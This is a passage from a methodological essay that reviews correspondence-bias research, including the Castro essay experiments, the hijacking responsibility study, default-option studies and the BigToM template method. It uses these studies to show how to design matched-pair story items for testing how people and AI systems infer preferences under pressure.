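| Gap between the essays | 42.24 | 21.23 | |

For the criticism, the constraint effect is the second score minus the first, because a lower score means a stronger attitude in the essay's direction.

Readers took the instruction into account, but it only halved the gap between their ratings of the two writers. Even when the instructor had picked the side, readers rated the writer who defended Castro as 21 points more pro-Castro than the writer who criticised him.

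The scale has no true neutral point, because the pro-Castro statements were milder than the anti-Castro ones and so easier to agree with. 44.10 is above the midpoint of 40, but that alone does not make it mildly pro-Castro. Comparing two versions avoids this problem, since both use the same statements.

Readers also disagreed much more about the assigned defence than about the other three versions. Their answers were typically about 12 points from the average (a variance of 147.65), compared with 3 or 4 points for each of the others (variances under 18). Jones and Harris think that some readers went by the essay while others dismissed it almost entirely because of the instruction. If so, few readers gave answers close to the average.

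### Why it matters which side the writer took

Jones and Harris were testing a theory about which choices are informative. An opinion that almost everyone would express reveals little about the person expressing it, whether they chose to express it or were told to. Most students at Duke disliked Castro, so a freely written defence of him was surprising and a criticism was not. They therefore predicted an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another condition. The instruction would change how much a defence revealed about its writer, but not how much a criticism did.

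The first experiment did not confirm this. The constraint effect was nearly three times as large for the defence, but it was also significant for the criticism, and the difference between the two effects could easily have arisen by chance. Each version had only 10 to 15 readers.

The ideal observer makes a similar prediction for Ana's canteen. Suppose nine in ten of her colleagues prefer tea. When she takes tea freely, the probability that she prefers it rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and when the coffee has run out it stays at 0.90. The constraint effect is only 0.09, compared with 0.40 when the two drinks are equally popular, so a reader who reasons perfectly would look almost insensitive to the constraint. The writer should therefore choose two options of roughly equal appeal and counterbalance which one the person takes.

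### Debaters and tape recordings

Some readers might have overlooked the exam question or found it implausible, so Jones and Harris changed the story for a second experiment with 97 students. The text was now a handwritten draft of an opening speech for a college debate, and a team adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose. Students know that debaters often argue for positions they don't hold. Before reading the draft, some readers had to write a speech on an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference to their ratings.

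Afterwards, readers rated how much choice the debater felt he had. Ratings for the two versions hardly overlapped. Readers of the assigned defence gave an average rating of 2.08, where 7 meant complete freedom, so inattention can't explain why they still inferred an attitude.

A third experiment, with 121 men, used tape-recorded speeches for or against racial segregation. The speaker had a New Jersey or Georgia accent and received a list of ready-made arguments beforehand. The scale ran from 15 (most in favour of segregation) to 105 (most opposed).

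| Speech | Speaker chose the side | Someone else chose the side | Constraint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, for Castro | 57.67 | 41.33 | 16.34 |
| Debate, against Castro | 22.89 | 23.74 | 0.85 |
| Northerner, for segregation | 37.65 | 59.73 | 22.08 |
| Northerner, against segregation | 90.06 | 89.50 | 0.56 |
| Southerner, for segregation | 28.88 | 47.87 | 18.99 |
| Southerner, against segregation | 80.80 | 73.15 | 7.65 |

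The interaction appeared in the debate and for the Northern speaker. Jones and Harris had expected the reverse for the Southerner, with the instruction mattering only when he spoke against segregation, but it mattered more when he spoke in favour. They suggest that participants may not have expected a Southern student to support segregation. That is plausible, since the Southern students at Duke seemed to differ more among themselves than the Northern ones did. But the explanation is post hoc, because nobody had asked participants what they expected of the speaker before they heard him. A version in which the character makes no choice, like the one in the toy experiments where she takes neither toy, would have provided a measure of those expectations.

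The debate experiment also included a speech that gave arguments for both sides. Readers rated its author's attitude toward Castro at about 41 if he had chosen freely, and about the same if the adviser had told him to attack Castro. If the adviser had told him to defend Castro, they rated him 33, presumably because he seemed reluctant. Pressure can therefore reverse an inference when someone only half complies, so the person in a pressure item should comply fully, as Ana does when she takes the tea.

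Readers also seem to have relied on their own opinions when the speech and the instruction conflicted. Among the seven readers who saw the assigned defence without first writing a speech, readers' own attitudes to Castro correlated at 0.93 with the attitudes they attributed to the debater. Seven people are too few to establish much, but choosing a topic on which readers have no strong views avoids the problem.

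### Repairing the scenario

The exam questions differ in more than who chose the side. The open question mentions both defence and criticism, while the fixed question mentions only one of them. The open question therefore reminds readers of the alternative, and the words "either" and "or" would let a language model tell the two versions apart without working out who decided what. Auditing for such surface cues is a separate job, but the writer can remove this one by naming both sides every time:

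- Free choice: "The exam had two questions, one asking for a defence of Castro's Cuba and one for a criticism. Each student chose one. This student answered the first."
- Pressure: "The exam had two questions, one asking for a defence of Castro's Cuba and one for a criticism. The instructor gave each student one. This student answered the first."

Kim and Park (2018), in *Methodological Errors in Attitude Attribution Paradigm*, had a related problem in two studies with American students. The essays argued for or against the idea that talking face to face is better than using email or the telephone. In the first study, the instruction that assigned a side told the writer to argue for it regardless of his or her actual attitude. The instruction that let the writer choose had no such phrase, so only one group of readers learned that the writer's opinion did not matter. In the second study, both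 instructions said that writing skill mattered and the writer's attitude did not, so they were better matched.

Nalipay's (2017) replication, *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, shows how a weak baseline can hide the constraint effect. Its 145 participants, all college students in the Philippines, read essays for or against the country's new Reproductive Health Law.

| Essay | Open instruction | Fixed side |
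|---|---|---|
| For the law | 53.97 | 52.75 |
| Against the law | 33.31 | 31.50 |
| Gap between the essays | 20.67 | 21.25 |

The instruction made no measurable difference, and Nalipay concludes that readers showed correspondence bias. But the open instruction only asked for a short essay about the law, as if opening a debate. It named neither side and did not say that the writer could choose, so readers may have assumed that someone had assigned the sides, as often happens in debates. The figures fit this explanation. The gap between the assigned essays is almost exactly the same as in 1967, while the gap between the supposedly free ones is about half what it was then. Comparing scores across different topics is risky, but the problem seems to lie mainly in the free-choice baseline.

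Nalipay checked that participants understood the instruction and thought the writer had followed it. But participants could understand an instruction to write about a law without knowing whether the writer was free to pick a side. The 1967 question about how much choice the debater felt he had would have been more likely to reveal this problem.

Readers can also have a good reason to infer an attitude from the essay itself. Jones and Harris suspected that a competent defence of Castro suggests the writer already knew the arguments and perhaps believed some of them. The list of arguments in their third experiment was meant to prevent this inference, but the speaker was free to ignore the list. Jones and Harris expected the effect to vanish only if the speaker had to read out a finished script.

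If the scenario needs an essay, then in both versions the instructor can give the writer a finished text to copy out. Otherwise, it is simpler to use a choice that can't be made well or badly, such as taking a cup of tea, which shows no special familiarity with tea.

A pressure item also has to establish that the person knew about the pressure. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, distinguish constraints that change what a person can do from those that change only what the person stands to gain or lose. An instruction is of the second kind, and it works only if the person is aware of it. Their example is a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights to a women's organisation. If she mistakes her audience for Catholic priests, the speech reveals her own view, even though observers can see that the audience wants to hear it. For Ana, the text should state that she heard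 her manager's order before she took the tea. If the manager gives the order after she has sat down with her cup, the scenario has the same words but no pressure. This version is a useful non-binding control because it mentions the constraint, although the constraint did not limit her choice.

### Bias or sound reasoning

Gilbert and Malone share the standard reading that these results show correspondence bias, and they give four causes for it. Observers may not know about the pressure, may misjudge how people usually respond to it, may see the behaviour as more extreme than it was, or may first attribute the behaviour to the person's character and then correct too little for the pressure.

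Against this stands the objection by Walker and colleagues that orders do not always work. Their model, in which pressure adds to attitude, has a simple formula:

log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

Here a is the probability that the writer produces a defence of Castro, d is the writer's attitude, and s is the strength of the instruction, which is 0 if the writer is free. With s set to 2 for an instruction to defend Castro, a writer with no opinion (d = 0) complies 88% of the time, an opponent with d = −2 half of the time, and a fierce opponent with d = −4 only 12% of the time. An observer who sees an assigned defence can therefore treat the fiercest opponents as unlikely, which shifts their estimate of the writer's attitude in Castro's favour.

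The observer starts from a range of possible attitudes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 2.5, and updates it with Bayes' rule. The second row of the table shows this calculation, with the results converted to the 10 to 70 scale. The third row shows the same calculation for an observer who expects the average student to be one unit against Castro.

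| | Defence, free | Defence, assigned | Criticism, free | Criticism, assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in the first experiment | 59.6 | 44.1 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Model, average student neutral | 60.2 | 52.4 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Model, average student against Castro | 54.9 | 43.5 | 15.8 | 20.1 |

Both observers keep a wide gap between the assigned essays without any error of reasoning. The second also produces the interaction the 1967 theory predicted, with a constraint effect of 11.4 for the defence and 4.3 for the criticism. The numbers depend on the settings, and Walker and colleagues claim only that the pattern matches.

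They test the model on three further sets of published results, all from essays about legalising marijuana:

- Readers who had seen a questionnaire suggesting that the writer was conservative or liberal took account of the instruction mainly when the essay contradicted that expectation.
- When a writer argued weakly for an assigned side, readers concluded that he really held the opposite view.
- Readers who knew that the writer already agreed with the essay still inferred that the researchers had pressed him to write it.

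The last result, from a 1982 study by Quattrone, is the hardest for the standard reading to explain. On that reading, people habitually explain behaviour by character, so the writer's known opinion should have been enough to explain the essay. In the model, this result and the original one both follow because neither an attitude nor an instruction fully determines what someone writes.

None of this uses new data, and other theories could produce the same patterns. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Morris and Larrick (1995) that offers more direct support. Participants rated the writer of an essay about Castro and estimated how likely his supporters and opponents were to write such an essay, with and without an instruction to do so. Their ratings were consistent with these estimates.

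The equivocal speech fits the model less well. A debater who was told to defend Castro and would not fully do so should seem more hostile to him than one who followed an order to attack him. Readers instead rated the second debater as more hostile, at about 24 compared with 33 for the first. Jones and Harris took this as further evidence that people give instructions too little weight. However, only seven people rated the reluctant debater, and the result could also mean that the attack was more forceful than the order required.

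The dispute is partly about what counts as a bias. In the compliance study mentioned earlier, about two thirds of students wrote the essay when told to. According to Gilbert and Malone, nearly three quarters of those asked to predict their own response said they would refuse. A reader who expects most people to refuse will sensibly conclude that a writer who complied was sympathetic to the essay's position. Gilbert and Malone count this as correspondence bias, because unrealistic expectations are one of their four causes. Walker and colleagues would call it sound reasoning from a mistaken estimate.

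The writer of a test doesn't have to settle this, but does need to know what readers expect. In a study by Walker and Vul, one group of people judged how hard it was to throw a coin into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool, and a separate group judged the skill of someone who had thrown one. In the same way, one group can estimate how many people who prefer coffee would obey Ana's manager, and a separate group can rate Ana's preference. If the test uses several levels of pressure, the first group has to make an estimate for each.

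### Letting readers say that they cannot tell

Readers in these experiments usually rate how far the writer agrees with a statement. Kim and Park point out that the middle of the scale describes a writer with neutral views. A reader who has no idea what the writer thinks cannot record that on the scale.

In their first study, before asking readers to rate the writer's attitude, they asked whether the readers could judge it correctly. When the writer had been assigned a side, 22 of 50 readers said they could not, compared with 3 of 48 when the writer had chosen. Those who said no still had to give a rating, and their ratings did not depend on which side the essay took. This suggests that part of the original result comes from making people answer a question they would rather have declined.

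Part of the effect remained. Over half of the readers of assigned essays said they could judge the attitude. Across all readers, assigning the side reduced the gap between the essays from 2.44 to 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, and from 4.00 to 2.32 in the second study. It is unclear how much the readers who felt able to judge relied on an assigned essay, because Kim and Park analysed them together with the readers of freely written ones.

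A confidence rating is a poor substitute for a "cannot tell" answer. In the second study, readers' confidence about the writer's attitude fell only from 6.16 to 5.46 out of 7 when the writer had been told which side to take. Their confidence about the essay's position also fell, from 6.40 to 6.00, although the text was the same in both cases.

For Ana and her manager's order, these results suggest asking the following, in this order:

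1. "Tomorrow Ana can choose freely between tea and coffee. Which will she take?" The scale runs from 0 (certainly coffee) to 100 (certainly tea), and 50 means that both are equally likely.
2. "Does the story tell you which drink Ana prefers?" The answers are "tea", "coffee" and "cannot tell".
3. "How free did Ana feel to take coffee?" The scale runs from "not at all" to "completely".

The rating comes first because the other questions draw attention to the constraint. Kim and Park concede that asking whether an accurate judgment was possible may have done this in their study. Everyone should give a rating, including those who then answer "cannot tell", since otherwise the constraint effect would be measured by comparing different kinds of reader. Answering 60 and then "cannot tell" is consistent, because a reader can lean slightly towards tea without claiming to know.

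The last question shows whether readers noticed the pressure. The researcher can add a factual question about what the manager said, but should be careful about dropping people who get it wrong. Kim and Park excluded 24 of 122 participants from one study and 16 of 114 from the other on such grounds. If more readers fail in one version than in the other, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, so it is safer to report the results with and without the readers who failed.

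An AI system should get the same questions in the same order, and the researcher should report how often it answers "cannot tell" separately from its average rating. The free-choice baseline should also offer "cannot tell" as an option. Otherwise, a system that gives that answer to every question about preferences would seem to be taking the manager's order into account.

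## The hijacked passenger: pressure in graded steps

In most of the essay experiments, writers either were assigned a side or chose one. Two conditions can show that pressure matters, but not whether readers distinguish a mild order from a severe one. *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2006) tested several levels of pressure in a story about a man who shoots his friend on a hijacked plane. It also varied whether the man wanted his friend dead.

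### Bill, Frank and the hijackers

Bill is on holiday with his wife and another couple when he finds proof that his wife is having an affair with the other man, Frank. On the flight home, hijackers seize the plane, give Bill a pistol with one bullet in it and order him to shoot Frank. Frank dies in every version. The pressure on Bill comes in three strengths:

- Moderate: there are three hijackers, and one points a pistol at Bill. Armed troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he could reason with the hijackers, stall, or shoot one of them.
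- High: there are eight hijackers, and four machine guns point at Bill. If he refuses, the hijackers will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers. Bill realises that he cannot resist.
- Absolute: the leader injects Bill with a "compliance drug", and Bill watches his own hand fire the pistol, "feeling like a puppet".

Bill's attitude has two versions. In one, he had decided during the holiday to kill Frank, and shoots him on the plane without reluctance. In the other, he had resolved to forgive the couple and is horrified by the order.

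In the first experiment, 72 students each read one story with moderate or high pressure. In the second, another 48 students each read one of the six combinations. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Bill is responsible for Frank's death. A third experiment asked 48 students at a different university how free Bill was to act differently. Their stories left out what Bill wanted, and they also read a version without hijackers, in which Bill buys a gun and shoots Frank in the street.

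| | No hijackers | Moderate | High | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill was free to do otherwise | 6.63 | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |
| Bill is responsible (wanted Frank dead) | – | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill is responsible (did not want it) | – | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |
| Bill is responsible (no separate text about desire) | 6.44 | – | – | – |

The responsibility ratings for moderate and high pressure are averages over the first two experiments. Stronger pressure lowered the ratings, and Bill's wanting Frank dead raised them by 1.0 to 1.7 points at each level of pressure, even when the drug had taken away Bill's control.

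These stories would need some changes before they could serve as matched pairs. The drug removes Bill's ability to refuse, so it limits availability rather than adding pressure. Woolfolk and his colleagues introduced it because some philosophers had objected that a man facing machine guns can still refuse.

The step from moderate to high pressure also changes the consequences of refusing. In the high version, Frank will die whatever Bill does, and eleven more people will die if Bill refuses. Readers may hold Bill less responsible because shooting Frank has become the least bad option, rather than because refusing is harder. A better step should make refusing worse for Bill without changing what happens to anyone else. Finally, the version without hijackers is a poor free-choice baseline, because Bill plans the killing himself.

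### When to state what the person wants

Readers usually assume that someone who acted at gunpoint was reluctant. Responsibility ratings could therefore fall as the pressure rises because readers think Bill wanted Frank's death less. Stating what Bill wanted rules that out. Ratings still fell by more than two points between moderate and absolute pressure, whichever attitude the story gave him.

If the question is what Bill wanted, however, the writer has to leave that out of the story, because otherwise the reader can just look up the answer. The writer also has to remove "horrified", "reluctantly" and any background that supplies a motive, such as the affair, which remains even in the third experiment.

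Items that state the desire are still useful as a check on an AI system. The writer can add "Ana wanted coffee" to the canteen story at every level of pressure and ask which drink she prefers. The answer should be coffee each time. If the system's rating moves towards or away from tea as the threats get worse, the system is responding to the language of pressure even though the story already states what Ana wants.

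### The weakest step: a default

A default is the option a person gets, or is expected to take, unless they choose something else. It is barely pressure, since nobody gives an order or imposes a penalty, but it can still explain a choice.

In *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025) showed 120 American adults a story about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate at school. A star marked the bowl the parents had picked as a good choice, and the children knew they could take either. Participants rated how much each child preferred one snack to the other. In a second study with another 120 people, the scale ran from −100 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 100 (likes chocolate a lot more).

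A child who took broccoli was rated −26 when the star was on the broccoli and −70 when it was on the chocolate. The star made much less difference to the ratings of children who took chocolate, which were 81 and 86. Liu and her co-authors conclude that accepting a default weakens the inference only when the default offers another explanation for the choice. Parents' advice could explain why a child eats broccoli, but it isn't needed to explain why she eats chocolate.

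Weary, Vaughn and colleagues (2006) similarly report that people who felt more uncertain about causes corrected their inferences more, but only when additional information offered a more compelling alternative explanation of the behaviour.

The broccoli result could also arise because observers already expect children to prefer chocolate. Suppose nine in ten children do, and the parents' pick settles the choice half of the time, whichever snack it is. Otherwise, a child takes the snack she prefers nine times in ten. For an ideal observer, the probability that a child who takes broccoli prefers it is 0.50 if she went against her parents and 0.16 if she followed them. For chocolate, the figures are 0.99 and 0.94. The star explains the choice of chocolate just as well as the choice of broccoli, but it has little effect for chocolate because the observer was already almost sure that the child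 prefers it.

Under either explanation, Ana's story should keep the two drinks about equally popular and give her a reason other than her own taste to follow the default. Readers may also differ in what they take a default to mean. Liu and colleagues mention that children aged 7 to 8 showed the opposite pattern from adults, with a large effect for chocolate and none for broccoli.

The star is better than an ordinary default here because Ana still has to choose. If the canteen put tea on her tray automatically, she would get tea by doing nothing, and her action would no longer match the other versions. Liu and colleagues count it as a limitation that the children in their study still had to pick a snack, but a matched pair needs that choice.

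### From a request to a threat

The remaining steps are a request, an order, a threatened loss and a threatened harm. Some evidence suggests that readers respond to such differences. Alicke, Zerbst and LoSchiavo (1996), in *Personal Attitudes, Constraint Magnitude, and Correspondence Bias*, note that the strength of the constraint had made surprisingly little difference in earlier research. They suspected this was partly because the usual constraint, random assignment to a side or a role, has small effects. When they used financial incentives and orders from a superior instead, the strength of the constraint did affect what people inferred.

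For Ana, every version can begin by saying that tea and coffee are both on the counter, that she knows this, and that the canteen has received a double delivery of tea by mistake. The delivery gives her manager a reason to favour tea that has nothing to do with the quality of the coffee. One sentence then changes:

| Step | What happens before Ana takes tea |
|---|---|
| Free choice | Her manager tells her to have whichever she likes. |
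| Default | Her manager has put a star on the tea urn to mark the suggested drink, and tells her she can have either. |
| Request | Her manager asks her to take tea. |
| Order | Her manager tells her to take tea. |
| Threatened loss | Her manager tells her to take tea or lose her free drinks for the week. |
| Threatened harm | Her manager tells her to take tea or lose her job. |

The same person applies the pressure throughout, so readers' views about managers and strangers can't produce the differences.

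The last step is hard to make believable. Few managers would sack someone over a cup of coffee, and a threat of violence would be stranger still. Readers may suspect that something is wrong with the manager or the coffee. Moving the story to a hijacked plane, where an armed man hands out the drinks, would make a violent threat plausible. But then even his polite request would sound like an order, so the scenario would no longer include weak pressure. A writer who needs the full range may have to use two settings and calibrate each separately.

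### Calibrating the steps

The order of the steps is so far only the writer's opinion. Woolfolk and his co-authors checked their order with the freedom ratings in the third experiment. They used separate participants to avoid revealing their interest in constraint to those in the first two experiments. The raters reliably distinguished all four versions.

A writer can follow the same plan with a few changes. Woolfolk's raters read about the shooting before they judged Bill's freedom, and they always read the version without hijackers first. It is safer to stop Ana's story just before she chooses, so that her choice can't affect the judgment, and to show each rater only one step of any given story. The raters then answer two questions:

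1. "How hard would it be for Ana to take coffee?"
2. "Out of 100 people in Ana's position who would rather have coffee, how many would take tea?"

The answers to the first question show whether the steps are in the right order. The answers to the second estimate the chance that someone who prefers coffee would take tea anyway, which the ideal observer needs for its calculation. The estimates in the table below are invented to show how that calculation works. As before, tea and coffee are equally popular, and people who are free to choose take their preferred drink nine times in ten. The last two columns give the probability that Ana prefers tea, first if pressure either overrides her preference or has no effect, and then if it adds to her preference.

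| Step | Coffee drinkers who would take tea | Pressure overrides | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Default | 20% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Request | 45% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Order | 70% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Threatened loss | 85% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Threatened harm | 97% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The two accounts of pressure now differ by at most about 0.01. They differed much more in the earlier calculation, which started from how often a person with no preference would comply. A writer who asks about people who prefer coffee therefore mostly doesn't need to decide which account is right.

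The curve also drops quickly and then flattens. A request lowers the probability by 0.22, but going from an order to a threatened harm lowers it by only 0.07. Suppose readers' ratings follow the curve on a scale from 0 to 100 and typically lie 20 points from their average. A researcher would need about 30 readers per step to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a default and a request, and about 700 to detect the difference between a threatened loss and a threatened harm. Most steps should therefore apply weak pressure, and the two threats can be merged if the sample is small.

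Raters may also notice an increase in pressure that has little effect on the main response. In Woolfolk's data, perceived freedom fell most between moderate and high pressure, by 2.13 points. But in the second experiment, where only about 16 people read the scenario at each level of pressure, responsibility ratings did not differ reliably between moderate and high pressure.

New readers then rate Ana's preference. The researcher predicts a monotonic trend, in which the average rating never rises as the pressure increases. Before looking at the results, the researcher fixes the order of the steps using the calibration ratings. One suitable test is the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which compares every pair of readers from different steps and counts how often the reader at the weaker step gave the higher rating.

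A system could produce a significant trend by lowering its rating by the same amount whenever a manager says anything about tea, whether it is a request or a threat of dismissal. Such a system responds to the presence of pressure but not to its strength. The researcher should therefore also compare the size of each drop with the curve and with the human ratings.

### Does the morality of the act change the pressure?

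The main objection to such a scale is that people's sense of how much pressure someone is under depends on whether the person did something wrong. Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, gave 52 people in a shopping mall a story about a ship's captain in a storm. His ship will flood unless he makes it lighter, and the only way to do this is to throw overboard his wife's expensive cargo in one version and his wife herself in the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that he "was forced" to do it averaged 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

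They found a similar difference with a scenario in which a hospital's chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. Fifty-six people rated how much they agreed that the hospital's rules forced the doctor to obey, and the average was 4.9 when the drug would cure the patient and 2.9 when it would kill her. Another 60 people rated whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the corresponding averages were 5.5 and 2.9.

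Phillips and Knobe think people first judge the option the person did not take. Keeping his wife on board is clearly right, so that option seems open to the captain, and he seems free. Letting the ship sink to save some cargo is so bad that it hardly seems an option.

The hospital stories are not well matched, because the doctor dislikes the patient he cures and likes the one he kills. The captain's story avoids this problem, but its result can be explained without morality as such. Most people would throw cargo overboard to save themselves, and far fewer would throw their wives. If participants took "forced" to mean that almost anyone would have done the same, their answers were reasonable. Phillips and Knobe did not ask how many captains would do it, so their data can't rule out this explanation.

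It is harder to explain in this way why the answer also depends on whom the question is about. In Phillips and Young's *Apparent Paradoxes in Moral Reasoning*, a school bully called Ralph threatens to beat up another boy, Tim, unless he lies to the principal. Seventy-five participants each rated one of three sentences:

| Sentence | Agreement out of 7 |
|---|---|
| "Tim was forced to lie to the principal about Sam by Ralph the bully." | 4.08 |
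| "Ralph the bully forced Tim to lie to the principal about Sam." | 5.62 |
| "It was by Ralph the bully that Tim was forced to lie …" | 6.22 |

All three sentences describe the same event. Grammar alone can't explain the difference, because the third is passive like the first. Phillips and Young argue that people consider what else Tim or Ralph could have done, depending on which of them they are thinking about. In another study, 80 people read about a commander who orders his soldiers to torture prisoners. Agreement that the soldiers had no other option averaged 5.2 after a statement about the commander and 3.4 after one about the soldiers.

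A matched pair partly avoids this objection because the act and most of its moral significance are the same in both versions. But the pressure may still seem weaker in the constrained version whenever the act is wrong, which would shrink the constraint effect. An AI system that shows a smaller effect for a killing than for a cup of tea may therefore be interpreting both stories as people do.

The simplest remedy is to use morally neutral choices. In *The paradox of moral focus* (Young and Phillips, 2011), a captain orders a sailor to throw cargo overboard. Participants gave similar answers about whether the captain forced the sailor and whether the sailor was forced. Their answers differed only when the order was to throw passengers overboard.

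In their last experiment, they told the story of the passengers once with the captain as the main character and once with the sailor, and asked whether the captain forced the sailor. The average answer was 5.11 in the captain's version and 3.96 in the sailor's, although the captain gave the same order in both. A threat takes more words than a request, so the stronger steps can easily turn Ana's story into one about her manager. To avoid this, the writer should keep Ana as the main character and the manager's part short.

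If a test needs morally serious choices, for example because the AI system will give advice about them, the researcher should measure perceived pressure for each item with the same two questions and use that estimate to calculate the item's curve. A chief of surgery's orders to cure a patient and to kill her would then count as different amounts of pressure, even if the chief used the same words. These estimates don't show whether morality also affects the preference rating directly. If readers' ratings still depart from the curve only in the items about wrongdoing, a direct effect is likely, and the researcher should report those items separately.

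## BigToM and OffTheRails: generating controlled variants from templates

Every version of Ana's story takes place in the same canteen. A system that rates these versions as people do may still fail on other constrained choices, so a test needs many different stories with the same structure. Writing them by hand is slow, and it is easy to introduce unintended differences between versions of a story.

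The benchmarks BigToM and OffTheRails address both problems with a template that splits a scenario into slots, one for each causal variable. A language model fills each slot once, and researchers assemble the versions by choosing which sentences to include. BigToM is about beliefs and OffTheRails is about moral judgment, so neither covers what a choice reveals about a preference, but their method can be adapted to do so with only a few changes.

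### One sentence for each variable

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced BigToM in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. It tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The researchers built it in three stages.

The first stage is a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. A person's perceptions shape her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together determine her actions. An event can also change the world without her noticing.

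In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote exactly one sentence for each variable. The prompt listed the slots and gave three finished examples. One of the resulting stories is about a barista called Noor:

| Slot | Content in Noor's story |
|---|---|
| Context | Noor works as a barista in a busy coffee shop. |
| Desire | She wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. |
| Percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
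| Belief | She believes that the pitcher holds oat milk. |
| Causal event | A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. |
| Percept of the event | Noor sees the swap, or she does not. |
| Random event | A musician starts to play. |

The model also wrote two possible actions, one for each belief Noor might end up with, along with the questions and answers.

The third stage assembles the sentences into two versions of the story. In one, Noor sees the swap and should believe that the pitcher holds almond milk (a true belief). In the other, she does not see it and should still believe that the pitcher holds oat milk (a false belief). All the other sentences are identical because GPT-4 wrote them only once.

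The same sentences support three kinds of question. In a forward belief item, readers learn what Noor saw and say what she believes. In a forward action item, they say what she will do. In a backward belief item, they learn what she did and work out what she must have believed. Each kind comes with a true or a false belief, with or without a sentence stating her initial belief, and with the causal or the random event. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions. In a 25th, readers say only what Noor believes before anything changes. With 200 templates, the benchmark has 5,000 items.

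BigToM contains only 200 stories. If a story is odd, all 25 of its items may be odd, so researchers should treat the story, not the item, as the unit when calculating the uncertainty of a result.

To check quality, two members of Gandhi and Fränken's team acted as experts and rated 100 templates with all their versions. They judged that 92% and 96% followed the assigned structure, and gave average scores of 4.33 and 4.35 out of 5 for whether the story tested what it should. Then 200 online participants rated a sample of items on how understandable, coherent and unambiguous they were. On average, BigToM's items scored 1.15 points higher than items from a large crowd-sourced benchmark and 0.26 higher than items written by researchers.

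Story quality depended heavily on the model. Two earlier OpenAI models made frequent common-sense mistakes, and still made too many after the team split the writing into smaller steps and had the models criticise and revise their own stories. GPT-4 broke the template's structure 2–3% of the time, which a program could detect. In another 1–2% of cases it was wrong about whether the character would know of the change, and a person has to read the story to notice that error.

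### Random events and joint scores

The random event is a control. When the musician starts to play, the milk stays the same, so Noor should still believe she has oat milk whether or not she sees him. A system that changes its answer whenever a character "sees" something would fail this version. A system that always repeats the first belief in the story would pass it but fail when Noor sees the swap, so a test needs both versions.

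Models from 2023 scored well on the control, in which the event was random. On backward belief items that stated the initial belief, GPT-3.5 was right 99% of the time in the control, but 10% of the time when the event was real and the character's action showed that she knew about it.

However, the assembly made some of the controls too easy. In one, the random event is a street musician's performance, and the reader must decide whether a baker called Naveen believes that his oven is hot or that a power cut has cooled it. The power cut belongs to the causal event, which this version leaves out, so the reader can reject that answer just because the story never mentions a power cut.

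Gandhi and colleagues count a correct answer on a false belief item only if the model also answered the true belief version correctly. On the backward belief items, GPT-4 was right in 62% of the true belief versions and 77% of the false belief versions. That averages about 70%, but it got both versions right in only 40% of the stories.

By subtraction, GPT-4 got only the true belief version right in 22% of stories, only the false belief version in 37%, and neither in 1%. The two versions have opposite correct answers, so in the 59% of stories where GPT-4 got exactly one right, it gave the same answer to both, regardless of what the character did.

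People also found these items the hardest. They answered 82% correctly for true beliefs and 72% for false ones, though this baseline comes from only 20 participants. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the arithmetic applies to any matched pair. A researcher who uses ratings can do the equivalent by calculating the constraint effect for each story before averaging.

A model might have an unfair advantage on a test it wrote, so the team had Claude 2 write 750 more items from 30 new templates. Neither model did better on its own items. GPT-4 scored 86% on both its own and Claude 2's, while Claude 2 scored 68% on its own and 71% on GPT-4's. This is less reassuring for a test of preferences, because the model that writes the stories also decides which options seem attractive, and it may make the same assumptions when it rates them.

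### From beliefs to preferences

BigToM's prompt asked GPT-4 for a question about desire. In one story, Mei is a pearl diver, and an octopus opens an oyster and reveals that it is empty. The desire question is whether Mei wants to collect this oyster or look for another. The answer depends on whether she noticed the octopus, so the question is about the plan that follows from her belief. The story already includes what she wants in the ordinary sense, which is a perfect pearl for her grandmother.

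In another example, the answer choices are that a farmer wants to water her crops with a working irrigation system or with a broken one, so the question can be answered without reading the story. None of the 25 conditions uses the desire question, and *AutoToM* (2025) lists only belief and action as the concepts that BigToM tests.

A preference item needs a different arrangement of the same slots:

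| Item | Percept of the event | Action | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | Varies | Left out | What does Noor believe? |
| Forward action | Varies | Left out | What will Noor do? |
| Backward belief | Left out | Varies | What does Noor believe? |
| Preference | Varies | Same in both versions | Which milk does Noor prefer? |

The writer must also take out the desire. In the original story Noor picks the milk because a customer asked for it, so her choice could not reveal her own taste. A revised version could go like this:

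- Noor is making herself a coffee, which she always has with milk. She knows that the left pitcher holds oat milk and the right one almond milk. A coworker lifts both to wipe the counter and puts them back the wrong way round.
- Seen: "Noor is facing the counter and sees this."
- Unseen: "Noor is facing the window and misses this."
- Noor pours milk from the left pitcher into her cup.

In both versions, Noor takes the left pitcher and ends up with almond milk. The story has to stop before she drinks, because her reaction to the taste would be new evidence.

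Suppose, as with Ana, that the two options are equally popular and people take the one they prefer nine times in ten. If Noor saw the swap, the probability that she prefers almond milk is 0.9. If she missed it, she thought she was pouring oat milk, so the probability is 0.1. The constraint effect is therefore 0.8, twice what it was when Ana didn't notice the coffee. It is larger because a mistaken belief about which option is which reverses the evidence about preference, rather than just removing it as ignorance of an option does.

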